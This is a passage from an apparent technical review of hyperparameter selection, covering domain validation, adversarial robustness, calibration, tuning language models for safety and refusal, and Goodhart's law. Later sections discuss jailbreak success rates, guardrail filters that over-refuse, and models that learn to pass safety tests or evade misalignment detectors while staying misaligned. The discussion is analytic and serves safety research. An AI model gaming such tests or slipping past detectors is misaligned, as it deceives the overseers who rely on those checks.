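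Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. *PEER pressure* (2025) still tunes hyperparameters on the test domain, as earlier work had done, though it also tests selection on other data.

Leave-one-domain-out validation looks like the natural choice, because it imitates the arrival of a new domain, but it did worse than pooled validation in their study. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better version could win. The rule took the 16 best of 64 configurations by pooled validation, then chose the one with the highest

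average accuracy on held-out domains − standard deviation across those domains.

A configuration with accuracies of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70 scores 0.62, while a steadier one with 0.68, 0.66 and 0.70 scores 0.66, so the rule selects the second. Zaveri designed the rule on two data sets, then tested it unchanged on two new ones with a total of 14 test domains. All 14 configurations it selected scored better on the training domains than those selected by pooled validation, but only five did better on the unseen domain. The average difference on the unseen domain was +0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to +1.0.

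The interval is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Training noise was part of the difficulty, as the sign of the difference changed between random seeds in 11 of the 14 comparisons. There was also little room for improvement on the two data sets used to design the rule, where pooled validation came within 0.9 points, on average, of the best of the 64 configurations. Leave-one-domain-out validation takes several times as many training runs per configuration, and in these experiments that computing would have been better used to run more seeds.

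Other 2026 studies find more room for improvement. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) studies models that infer what a phone's owner is doing from its sensors. Using validation on the training domains to choose checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) recovered about 53 percent of the gain available to an oracle in one setting and 26 percent in another. One network was 1.0 points worse than ordinary training when validation chose the checkpoint and 2.8 points better when the oracle did. These figures exaggerate the loss somewhat, because part of the oracle's lead is luck. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the configuration with the best validation score was not the best on at least one outside data set, but many of the differences were within noise.

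Pooled validation is a sensible default for a team with no data from the new domain. A few hundred labeled examples from that domain would be more useful than a more sophisticated selection rule, and would be enough to check whether the leading configurations rank in the same order there.

### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network resist small malicious changes to its inputs. It attacks each training image and trains the network on the result. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and keeps the total change within a limit ε.

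Robustness of this kind usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) charts published robust models on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. These models classified between 82 and 94 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.4 percent for the best ordinary model. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, their accuracy was between 27 and 64 percent. The ε used in training is one hyperparameter that controls this trade-off. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.0 to 79.8 percent as ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

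A team can treat tuning for robustness as a constrained search. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) maximized robustness while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) evaluated 19,208 configurations and found that ordinary and adversarial training need different settings. Tuning the two phases separately cut the error by up to 80 percent on clean images and 43 percent on attacked ones. They also found that the results of adversarial training methods that take little computation predicted those of more demanding methods well enough to guide a search.

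A search may need more than one robustness score. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied attackers who prepare images on a substitute model and attackers who repeatedly query the real one. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to the first kind by up to 64 percent, and raising it improved robustness to the second by up to 28 percent. A search that measured robustness to only one kind would tend to pick a learning rate that leaves the model more vulnerable to the other.

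An influential result on tuning concerns the length of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps improving robustness on the training images but reduces it on new ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy peaked at 56.8 percent, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and ended at 48.6 percent. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it fell from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. (These figures are 100 minus the reported error rates.)

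TRADES, a newer method that explicitly balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6 percent on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. That score came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same network and attack, it reached 57.7 percent. They conclude that early stopping alone can match nearly all the gains that researchers had credited to newer algorithms.

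Both scores come from checkpoints picked on the test set, so both are a little too high. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network, with 1,000 images held out from training. Using those images to decide when to stop gave 53.1 percent on the test set, against 53.3 for the best checkpoint. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a decline of eight points but too large to rank two methods that differ by one. Of the other remedies they tried, such as stronger weight penalties, only adding unlabeled images in combination with early stopping beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8 percent.

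### Tuning against a weak attack

Measured adversarial accuracy depends on the attack, and a search makes the error worse by favoring configurations on which the attack works badly. Suppose configuration X keeps 55 percent accuracy under a quick attack and 40 percent under a thorough one, while Y keeps 52 and 46 percent. A search that uses the quick attack selects X, although Y is more robust to the thorough one. More validation images would not help, since the quick attack would work badly on those too.

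Measured robustness can differ between attacks by more than the gains researchers hope for. *Catastrophic Overfitting* reports a network with 51.3 percent accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. That difference is as large as the whole benefit of early stopping on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes the failure it is named after, in which networks trained with a quick one-step attack suddenly lose almost all their robustness but remain highly accurate on unaltered images. A team that also validated with the one-step attack could miss this failure.

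Some defenses only hide the information that an attack uses. PGD, for example, follows the network's gradients, so it can fail on a network whose gradients are uninformative, even if other attacks would easily fool that network. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did much worse when researchers tested them with AutoAttack.

Running the strongest attack in every trial would be slow. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training, and runs AutoAttack only on the final models. For a hyperparameter search, it would be safer to run the strong attack on validation data for the last five or ten candidates before choosing among them. Testing only the winner may reveal that its score was too high, but not which candidate to use instead.

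### Temperature scaling

Calibration is different because a cheap correction after training often works. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, has a single setting T. It replaces the probability pᵢ of each class with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

With T = 2 and two classes, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, since the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1. Values of T above 1 lower confidence and values below 1 raise it. The most probable class stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change. The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, where the log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

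Scaling doesn't change the predictions, but it can change decisions based on a score threshold. A lender that approves applicants with at least an 85 percent chance of repaying would turn down some of them if scaling lowered their scores, so it should set its threshold after scaling.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that a search that minimizes log loss can pick the wrong model if the models are calibrated afterwards. Log loss is the sum of a calibration error, which uses a different formula from the binned one described earlier, and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the model separates the classes. Temperature scaling can remove much of the calibration error but leaves the refinement error unchanged. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.40, of which 0.10 is calibration error, and model Q has a loss of 0.36, of which 0.01 is calibration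 error. An ordinary search picks Q, but if scaling removes all the calibration error, P's loss falls to 0.30 and Q's only to 0.35.

They recommend choosing both the stopping time and the hyperparameters by validation loss after temperature scaling. On three image data sets, this gave lower test loss than stopping on ordinary validation loss and scaling afterwards. They also used it to choose among 30 random configurations on tabular data. It helped in most cases on the 65 tables with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller tables were noisy and unclear. For logistic regression, they prove that the penalty strength that minimizes calibration error generally differs from the one that minimizes refinement error.

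Calibration error therefore rarely needs to be its own objective when one temperature can correct it, but one temperature cannot correct every pattern. In the earlier calibration example, 60 predictions at 0.9 were overconfident and 40 at 0.6 were underconfident. If there are two classes, the best temperature is about 1.5, which lowers the confidences to 0.81 and 0.57. The expected calibration error falls from 0.08 to 0.04, but the 40 underconfident predictions become more underconfident.

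The same thing happens when a model is overconfident about one group of people and underconfident about another. A separate temperature for each group would fix it, but only if each person's group is known and the law permits using it. Otherwise, the search should include calibration within each group. The search should also include calibration if the model will be used on data from new domains, since a temperature fitted to the old ones may not suit them.

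Tuning for other goals can also disturb calibration. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that repeating or dropping training examples harms calibration, and Just Train Twice repeats examples heavily. A team using such a method should fit the temperature last. The same paper cites a 2008 finding that combining hyperparameter tuning with correction afterwards can work better than either alone.

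When calibration error is an objective, the limit on accuracy loss needs to be set carefully. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares ways of calibrating language models and selects the configuration with the lowest calibration error among those that keep more than 80 percent of the baseline accuracy. For a Llama model with an accuracy of 66.8 percent, that would allow a drop to 53.4 percent. Temperature scaling brought the same model's calibration error to 0.022 with no loss of accuracy, so a method that retrains the model should at least achieve a lower error than that. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of corrections, measures how much each one reduces calibration error and how much it damages the model's ability to separate the classes.

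## Tuning language models for safety and refusal

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 image networks for one study. No team could do that with large language models, because training one from scratch can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks. A search that needs 50 or 100 trials therefore has to vary settings that can be changed without retraining from scratch.

| Setting | What each trial requires |
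|---|---|
| Size of the model, mix of its original training data | Training a new model |
| Fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate | Training an existing model a little further, then generating answers to test prompts |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) | New answers |
| Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word | New answers |
| Code around the model | New code, then new answers |
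| Threshold of a content filter | Only rescoring stored answers |

Teams that rent a model through a provider's service usually cannot change its weights, which leaves them the last four rows.

### Learning rates and lost refusals

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task by training it on a smaller data set. It can also weaken the model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as inevitable and derives limits on how well a model can keep both safety and capability. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the damage.

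They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, a collection called Dolly. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples the model sees at once) and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. With the default settings, the model gave harmful answers to 15.96 percent of 520 harmful prompts, or 83 of them. With the best settings, the rate was 4.62 percent, or 24 prompts. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, was 4.89, compared with 4.46 for the default. (Another table in the paper gives the default model 3.88, so a difference of half a point may mean little.)

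Small batches and high learning rates change the weights in large, erratic steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that refusals survive only in a fairly small region around the original weights, while general helpfulness survives in a much larger one. To test this, they added random noise to the original model's weights. Refusals had disappeared at a noise level where helpfulness was declining only slowly. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to answer harmful prompts more often.

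The gain looks smaller on harder tests. The table shows results for three models fine-tuned on Dolly, before and after tuning. Both the disguised and the harmless prompts come from a collection called WildJailbreak.

| Model | Plain harmful prompts answered | Disguised harmful prompts answered | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
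| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

All three tuned models still answered about half or more of the disguised harmful prompts, and all three did worse on harmless ones. The scores are consistent with a set of 210 harmless prompts, so no single drop is conclusive, but the three together are unlikely to be chance. Some of the improvement is therefore probably extra caution, but not all of it. Refusing a random 7 percent of all prompts would have lowered the Llama model's score on harmless prompts by about as much as tuning did, but it would have reduced the share of plain harmful prompts the model answered only from 16 to 15 percent.

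Kim and colleagues use a crude test for harmful answers. An answer counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal", "unethical" and even "Hello!", so detailed instructions with a warning that the act is illegal would pass. The score from a language-model judge that rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34. They describe no separate validation set for picking the best settings, which makes the 4.62 percent figure slightly too low, though with 520 prompts the bias is probably no more than a point or two. The lack of repeated runs with different seeds is a bigger weakness, since the seed alone can noticeably change how harmful a fine-tuned Llama model appears.

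The choice of data mattered at least as much as the training settings. Training on a different instruction data set, Orca, with the default settings produced no harmful answers on the same 520 prompts and an MT-Bench score of 4.83. A team that can choose between data sets should include that choice in the search.

These trials are practical for a model of this size. One epoch on Dolly took about 45 minutes on two GPUs, so 12 configurations of three epochs each would take about 27 hours. Kim and colleagues still think a grid search requires too much computation, and they propose averaging the weights during training to keep them closer to their starting values. The averaged Llama model answered 2.7 percent of plain harmful prompts and 37.3 percent of disguised ones, and it scored 80.0 on harmless prompts, almost as high as the default. But its MT-Bench score was only 4.33, and the method adds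 another hyperparameter, the strength of the averaging. At a higher strength, the model answered no harmful prompts, but its MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

These findings do not refute Chen and colleagues, because safety and capability can trade off along the Pareto front even when the usual default settings lie well behind it. The drop on harmless prompts suggests that tuning also moves a model along the front.

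These experiments use the safety score only to choose among finished models. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead uses safety during training, by limiting the share of cases in which fine-tuning makes the model less safe. The usual method adds an average safety loss to the training loss, but that average can improve even when the model starts answering a few dangerous prompts it used to refuse. The paper reports better performance on the new task and fewer such regressions than with weighted averages.

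### Choosing among training objectives

A team can also change what fine-tuning optimizes. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on the same data with otherwise identical settings. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, legal questions and two other subjects, then attacked it with five kinds of disguised prompt. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over training runs of different lengths. The 95 percent intervals extend 1 to 2 points each way.

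| Objective | What it does | Mathematics | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the example answers more probable | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | Does the same, but half the training prompts openly ask for some bad behavior | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt | 9.5% | 12.3% |
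| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference comparison | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes departures from the original model's predictions | 11.5% | 12.0% |

Only ORPO on mathematics stands out. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning and DPO are consistently more vulnerable than the others, but in these averages supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest rate on mathematics. Their evidence from longer training is stronger. The objectives were equally vulnerable up to 50,000 tokens (word pieces) of training, but differed at 200,000 tokens and above. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting had 73.5 percent accuracy on mathematics and an attack success rate of 9.3 percent, while ORPO had 60.0 percent accuracy and an attack success rate of 8.7 percent. The 0.6-point difference in attack success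 is well within the noise, so few teams would give up 13.5 points of accuracy for it.

The comparison is also imperfectly controlled. DPO and ORPO trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so they received safety information that supervised fine-tuning did not. The researchers did not tune each objective. They fixed the weights of the KL penalty at 0.001 and ORPO's preference term at 0.05, and other weights could change the ranking. Every run used a batch size of 2, although Kim and colleagues found that small batches weaken refusals.

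The researchers also asked the models questions about personality traits such as manipulativeness and narcissism. After long training, inoculation prompting moved the model toward these traits about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no measurable shift. A search that optimized accuracy and used attack success as its only safety score would favor inoculation prompting without detecting this change.

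### A worked case: system prompts and filters

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) treats the protections around a fixed model, Mistral 7B, as hyperparameters. The study is small, and Abdulkadir is open about most of its limits. It is a useful worked case because readers can trace what went wrong in the full results table.

Each configuration turns each of four safety instructions in the system prompt on or off. Two tell the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its rules, and two forbid it to write malware. The configuration also sets a filter to one of three modes. The filter is a small classifier that reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. In "mild" mode it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the probability is at least 0.5, and in "strict" mode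 if it is at least 0.8. This gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

The grid search ran all 48 on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. Then Optuna, an open-source tuning library, ran 24 trials with only 10 prompts of each kind. It minimized a weighted sum of four rescaled metrics:

0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts flagged + 0.1 × response time.

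Abdulkadir re-scored Optuna's five best configurations on all 150 prompts, and they matched or slightly beat the best of the grid. Abdulkadir reports that Optuna needed about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time, but the evaluation count leaves out the re-scoring. With re-scoring included, Optuna took 24 × 30 + 5 × 150 = 1,470 model runs, about a fifth of the grid's 48 × 150 = 7,200.

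The evaluation is too noisy to separate the best configurations. Leaving out response time, the best few in the grid have weighted sums within 0.004 of each other, but with 50 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the sum is about 0.03. At least 20 of the 48 configurations are within one standard error of the best. In the fast loop the standard error is about 0.07, half the distance between the best and worst configurations in the grid. The paper also has no random-search baseline. A random half of the 48 configurations would contain at least one of the top five 98 percent of the time, so Optuna's success on this problem is weak evidence for guided search.

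The instructions against malware had no visible effect. With the mild filter, configurations with both malware instructions averaged a malware success rate of 43.5 percent, as did configurations with neither. Abdulkadir credits the combination of all four instructions and the mild filter with a low rate of flagged answers to harmless prompts (22 percent), but the mild filter with no safety instructions had the same rate.

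The strict filter blocks fewer answers than the mild one because its threshold is higher, so the mode names are reversed. The table shows approximate averages over the combinations of instructions.

| Filter | Malware success | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| Mild (0.5) | 44% | 90% | 23% |
| Strict (0.8) | 47% | 92% | 28% |

Abdulkadir highlights that the strict filter alone cut malware success from 48 to 38 percent, while the mild filter alone cut it to 44 percent. But the mild filter blocks every answer the strict one would block, so it could not have done worse on the same answers. The six-point difference comes from randomness, because the model wrote new answers for each configuration.

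**One classifier is both filter and judge.** Abdulkadir acknowledges that the two roles share blind spots. The results suggest a worse problem, that the judge may be counting refusals as successful attacks. If the judge also counts an exchange as harmful at a probability of 0.5 (the paper does not give the judge's cutoff), no answer that passed the mild filter could count as a successful attack, because the filter would already have replaced any answer that scored that high. The remaining "successes" would all be the filter's fixed refusals, flagged because the classifier reads them together with a harmful prompt. Jailbreak success was exactly 90 percent in 14 of the 16 configurations with the mild filter, as expected if the classifier kept scoring the same refusal after the same prompts. Abdulkadir concludes that jailbreaks mostly defeat these protections. That may be true, but these results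 don't establish it. Reading a dozen of the flagged exchanges would have shown whether they were refusals.

**None of the metrics measures over-refusal.** As a stand-in, Abdulkadir uses the third metric, the share of harmless prompts whose final answers the classifier flags, but replacing a good answer with a refusal can only lower that share. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 39 percent of the answers to harmless prompts. With the same cutoff of 0.5, the mild filter would replace all of those answers with refusals. The real over-refusal rate would then be at least 39 percent, even though the metric improves to 23 percent. A configuration that refused everything would do very well on the weighted sum.

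Most of these problems can be fixed with little extra compute. The filter does not affect what the model writes, so each of the 16 combinations of instructions needs only one set of answers, which takes 2,400 model runs instead of 7,200. Any number of thresholds can then be applied to the same stored answers, so random variation in the answers no longer affects the comparison. Alternatively, the original 7,200 runs could cover three times as many prompts. A different judge should score the answers, ideally without seeing the filter's probabilities, and a separate metric should count refusals of harmless prompts. A team with limits on attack success and over-refusal could then apply learn-then-test to the final candidates. Abdulkadir also recommends separate objectives or constraints for a real deployment, since the weights in the study were picked by hand.

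### Decoding settings

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and decoding settings determine how one is chosen. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and other settings restrict it to the most probable words. A repetition penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely, or more likely if its value is below 1.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched over five such settings and three short system prompts with NSGA-II. They first tested four small models on 137 harmful prompts. Qwen 3.5 0.8B gave harmful answers 46.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B only 2.9 percent, but the second model often just refused. Their two objectives were therefore a low rate of harmful answers and high relevance, which they measured as the similarity between the answer and the prompt. For Qwen, the tuned settings improved both,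 with large effects.

The researchers ran separate searches on two harmful prompts, one about a fake banking website and one about making bullets, and scored each set of tuned configurations on the same prompt used to select it. Each configuration produced five answers, and one with Qwen's average harmful rate has about a 4 percent chance of producing five harmless ones. A population of 20 over 15 generations gives up to 300 configurations. If all 300 had that average rate, about 13 would score a perfect zero by luck. The researchers repeated the search ten times, but this does not remove the selection bias, because they again reported the scores of each run's own winners.

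d'Aloisio and colleagues also found that the repetition penalty mattered most for both objectives, and that the winning values were always below 1, which encourages repetition. This result needs checking against the answers, because one that repeats the words of the question is likely to have a high similarity score. It is also less useful, which makes it less likely to count as harmful, since their definition requires a harmful answer to be useful. They show one tuned answer that refuses to help with the fake website and suggests constructive alternatives, but one example doesn't rule out that others were merely repetitive. They call the evaluation preliminary and list the single model, the two prompts and the automatic judges as limitations.

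### Whole question-answering systems

The search by Barker and colleagues is better protected against this kind of luck. They tuned the language model, the temperature, the retrieval model, and the size, number and overlap of the retrieved passages. The first 20 of their 50 trials were spread evenly over the possible configurations. The other 30 were chosen by an acquisition function based on a version of expected hypervolume improvement designed for noisy scores. They tested the method on a 1,000-page accounting handbook, with 30 questions for the search and 20 for testing, and on medical texts, with 43 questions for each.

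Bayesian optimization found clearly better fronts than random or evenly spread trials on both tasks over five random seeds, and the version that allowed for noise beat the one that did not. A reference point of $2,000 per million questions, 20 seconds per answer, and scores of 50 out of 100 for safety and helpfulness kept useless systems from counting.

Safety and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, as did cost and response time, but improving one pair usually worsened the other. Larger passages and a larger retrieval model made answers safer but slower. Barker and colleagues found that a small loss of safety and helpfulness often allowed large savings in cost and time. Temperatures above 1 made all four objectives worse. No configuration was optimal on both tasks, so settings tuned on financial questions will probably not be the best ones for medical questions.

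Two details weaken the evidence. A tool from Trustwise, the company that employs most of the authors, scored both safety and helpfulness. The published procedure also picks the final configuration from the Pareto front on the test questions, so the winner's test scores are again too optimistic. The comparison between search methods is less affected, because every method gets the same treatment.

### A coding agent as the search method

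The settings in all these studies come from a list that someone wrote beforehand. Mukherjee and Tanjim removed this restriction by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrite the program around the model. The program can change prompts, call the model several times, check answers or send different requests down different paths. The search works as follows:

1. The agent reads the earlier programs, their scores, and records of each call to the model.
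2. It makes one structural change to the current best program, such as adding a checking step.
3. Automatic checks reject programs that contain forbidden operations or fail a dry run.
4. The program runs on 50 search examples in a sandbox, with limits on time and on calls to the model.
5. It replaces the current best only if it has a higher reward.

The reward is accuracy + safety − a token penalty, and saving 1,000 tokens raises it as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. The agent also sees the three scores separately, so it can tell which one a change affected. When Mukherjee and Tanjim gave it only the combined reward, the average safety score on test data fell from 0.781 to 0.754. Step 3 matters because the search executes code that no person has reviewed. The checks forbid access to files and the network, among other things.

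Most of this still takes little compute compared with training. Each capability task, such as writing database queries, took about 100 program evaluations, and each of three safety tasks took about 25. The whole search used about 9 million input and output tokens, not counting the agent's own, and the final tests on 12 language models used another 6 million.

In the safety tasks, the right answer depends on who is asking. The search produced a program that reads the user's profile before the request and follows an ordered list of checks. Other methods put safety rules and the request into one prompt and asked the model to analyze whether the request was safe. An engineer can read the program and judge whether its rules make sense, which is much harder with changed model weights.

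The main comparison, 0.781 against 0.569 for a search on accuracy alone, is weaker than it appears. An appendix shows that the accuracy-only method ran no search on the three safety tasks, so 0.569 is the score of a hand-written starting program that nobody had tuned for them.

| Safety task | No search | Staged search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 44.4 | 55.7 | 65.5 |
| Physical harm | 70.6 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
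| Mental-health harm | 56.6 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

The largest gain, on mental-health harm, appeared in every version of the search, including one without the safety guidance file, which reached 93.3. The comparison shows that searching for safety helps a lot, but it gives little evidence about how many objectives the search should have. TextGrad, which improves prompts using written feedback, is a fairer comparison and scored 0.747 on the three tasks.

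Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers in these tests, and Mukherjee and Tanjim had GPT-5.4 also score a sample of 120 cases. The two judges agreed closely, and the new programs still scored more than 30 points higher than the untuned ones on every task. This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation for the lead, but both judges could share a mistake.

### Joint search against staged search

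Mukherjee and Tanjim compare joint search over all objectives with a staged search that first improves accuracy and safety, then reduces tokens while keeping accuracy within two points. Their central finding is that joint search does better. They report that it scored an average of 0.611 over ten tasks with 572 tokens per example, while staged search scored 0.584 with 667 tokens.

Their explanation is that the first stage commits the search to a design that uses many tokens. In checking factual claims, for example, the staged search began with a program that splits each claim into parts and verifies them in a second call, using about 1,483 tokens per claim. The second stage could shorten that program but not replace it. Joint search, which aimed to save tokens from the start, found a program that gives a verdict in one call and checks further only when the verdict is uncertain, using about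 536 tokens per claim.

This argument makes sense, and it would apply to any search with a few early decisions that are hard to undo. However, the evidence that joint search is more accurate is thin. The paper's table of results by task does not match its summary. In the table, staged search has the higher average accuracy on the seven capability tasks, 55.3 percent against 54.6, mainly because it was 11 to 12 points better at multiple-choice questions and at finding names in text. Joint search is still ahead over all ten tasks, but by 0.7 points instead of the summary's 2.7. Its lead comes entirely from the safety tasks, and mostly from illegal activity, where the ten-point difference is based on 50 test examples.

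The paper also describes the staged version inconsistently, placing safety in the first stage in most places but in the second stage in one appendix. Each version appears to have run once per task. The error bars cover differences between the 12 language models but not between repeated searches, which can be large. When Mukherjee and Tanjim repeated one safety search without the task-specific guidance files, its combined score rose by 20 percent because the agent found a more cautious program that the files had steered it away from. Joint search is a reasonable default because it saved tokens and looks no worse overall. Several repeated searches of each kind would be needed to establish whether it is also better at finding safe systems.

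### What developers have published

None of these experiments shows how a company chose the settings of a released model. Most used small open models, and the rest tuned prompts and code around commercial models without changing their training. The only account here of a developer's process is second-hand. Kim and colleagues describe how Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through a "break-fix" cycle, in which teams prepared data, trained the model on safety, ran benchmarks, attacked the model, identified its weaknesses and started again.

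Each round of such a cycle uses safety scores to decide what to train on next, so the cycle resembles a slow search in which people choose the trials. Unlike the methods above, it lets the team invent new tests when the model fails unexpectedly. But the description includes no list of the configurations Microsoft tried, no limit on over-refusal and no final test on data kept out of the cycle. Other developers may well select training settings by safety or over-refusal scores, but without published trial logs, outsiders cannot tell how much of a released model's safety score reflects selection.

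## Does selecting on a metric change behaviour or only the score?

A search keeps the configuration with the best score, so the score on the search's own data almost always improves. The model's behavior may improve as much, less, or not at all. This depends on the metric and on whether the search only chooses among models or also shapes them to suit the metric.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more exact version uses two quantities, the quality Q that people care about and the metric M that stands in for it. Among models that nobody has chosen or trained using M, those that score m have an average quality of E[Q | M = m]. Goodhart's law predicts that models that score m because someone optimized for M will have an average quality lower than E[Q | M = m].

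Suppose a team measures many untuned chatbots and finds that those answering 5 percent of the harmful prompts in its test answer about 8 percent of the harmful requests from real users. The team then optimizes another chatbot until it also answers 5 percent of the test prompts. If Goodhart's law applies, this chatbot will answer more than 8 percent of real harmful requests, perhaps 20 percent.

A model can score well and still behave disappointingly for three reasons. Writers often call all three Goodhart's law, but only the last breaks the relation between M and Q.

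The selected model's score may be partly luck, as the best score of a long search usually is. The relation E[Q | M = m] already allows for this, so the error comes from taking the score at face value. Scoring the model on new cases of the same kind corrects that error.

The metric may also miss bad behavior that its test prompts don't trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, can leave models that still behave badly when a prompt contains certain cues. A search that scored models on prompts without those cues would count such a remedy as a success, and testing on new prompts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

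How much an omission matters depends on how closely the metric tracks the quality of interest among the candidates. Suppose both are normally distributed with correlation r. The best of 100 random candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the metric and, on average, 2.5 × r above the mean on the quality. That gain is 2.0 standard deviations when r = 0.8 and 0.5 when r = 0.2, so even a weak proxy helps a little. Selection does harm if the correlation is negative, as when a search for a low attack success rate picks models that refuse more harmless requests.

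Finally, the model may learn to pass the test without having the quality the test is meant to measure. A chatbot that loses reward for using certain phrases can learn to give the same bad advice in other words. Few models did this before the training, so a clean score was decent evidence of good advice, but it no longer is afterwards.

### MacDermott's argument

In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that choosing among finished models is much safer than training on the same test, in an essay called *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on what developers should train on, summarizes the argument. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) The argument has three premises:

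1. Developers have a list of training ideas. A model trained on a random idea from the list has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, which means that it really pursues what its developers want.
2. They have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.
3. The test is easy to get around. Any misaligned model that fails it has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

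Suppose the developers add a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. By the third premise, a misaligned model can avoid the penalty through a tiny change in its weights and stay misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, but the share of aligned models stays at about 10 percent.

Now suppose they train without the penalty, test each finished model, discard it if it fails and try another random idea. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned. About 90 of each group pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Since 18 percent of models pass, the developers need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

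The 50 percent figure follows from arithmetic, because the test does not affect how any model is trained and so cannot change the relation between passing and being aligned. The 10 percent figure is a prediction about training. It assumes that the penalty moves a failing model to the nearby misaligned model that passes, but the penalty might instead move the model toward an aligned one.

### Testing the argument

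The calculation is easier to vary in odds. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned),

which here is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1. The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and selection can never improve the odds by more than this factor.

A bad test limits how much selection can do. If 1 percent of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2 percent. Combining tests helps, but it takes seven of this strength, with independent errors, to get above 50 percent. This objection to selection is correct, but it doesn't support training on the test, which by MacDermott's reasoning would leave the aligned share at 1 percent.

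A more serious difficulty for tuning is that most searches use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing candidates at random. The misaligned models that pass might, for example, all come from one tenth of the possible settings, such as those that make answers too vague for the test to judge.

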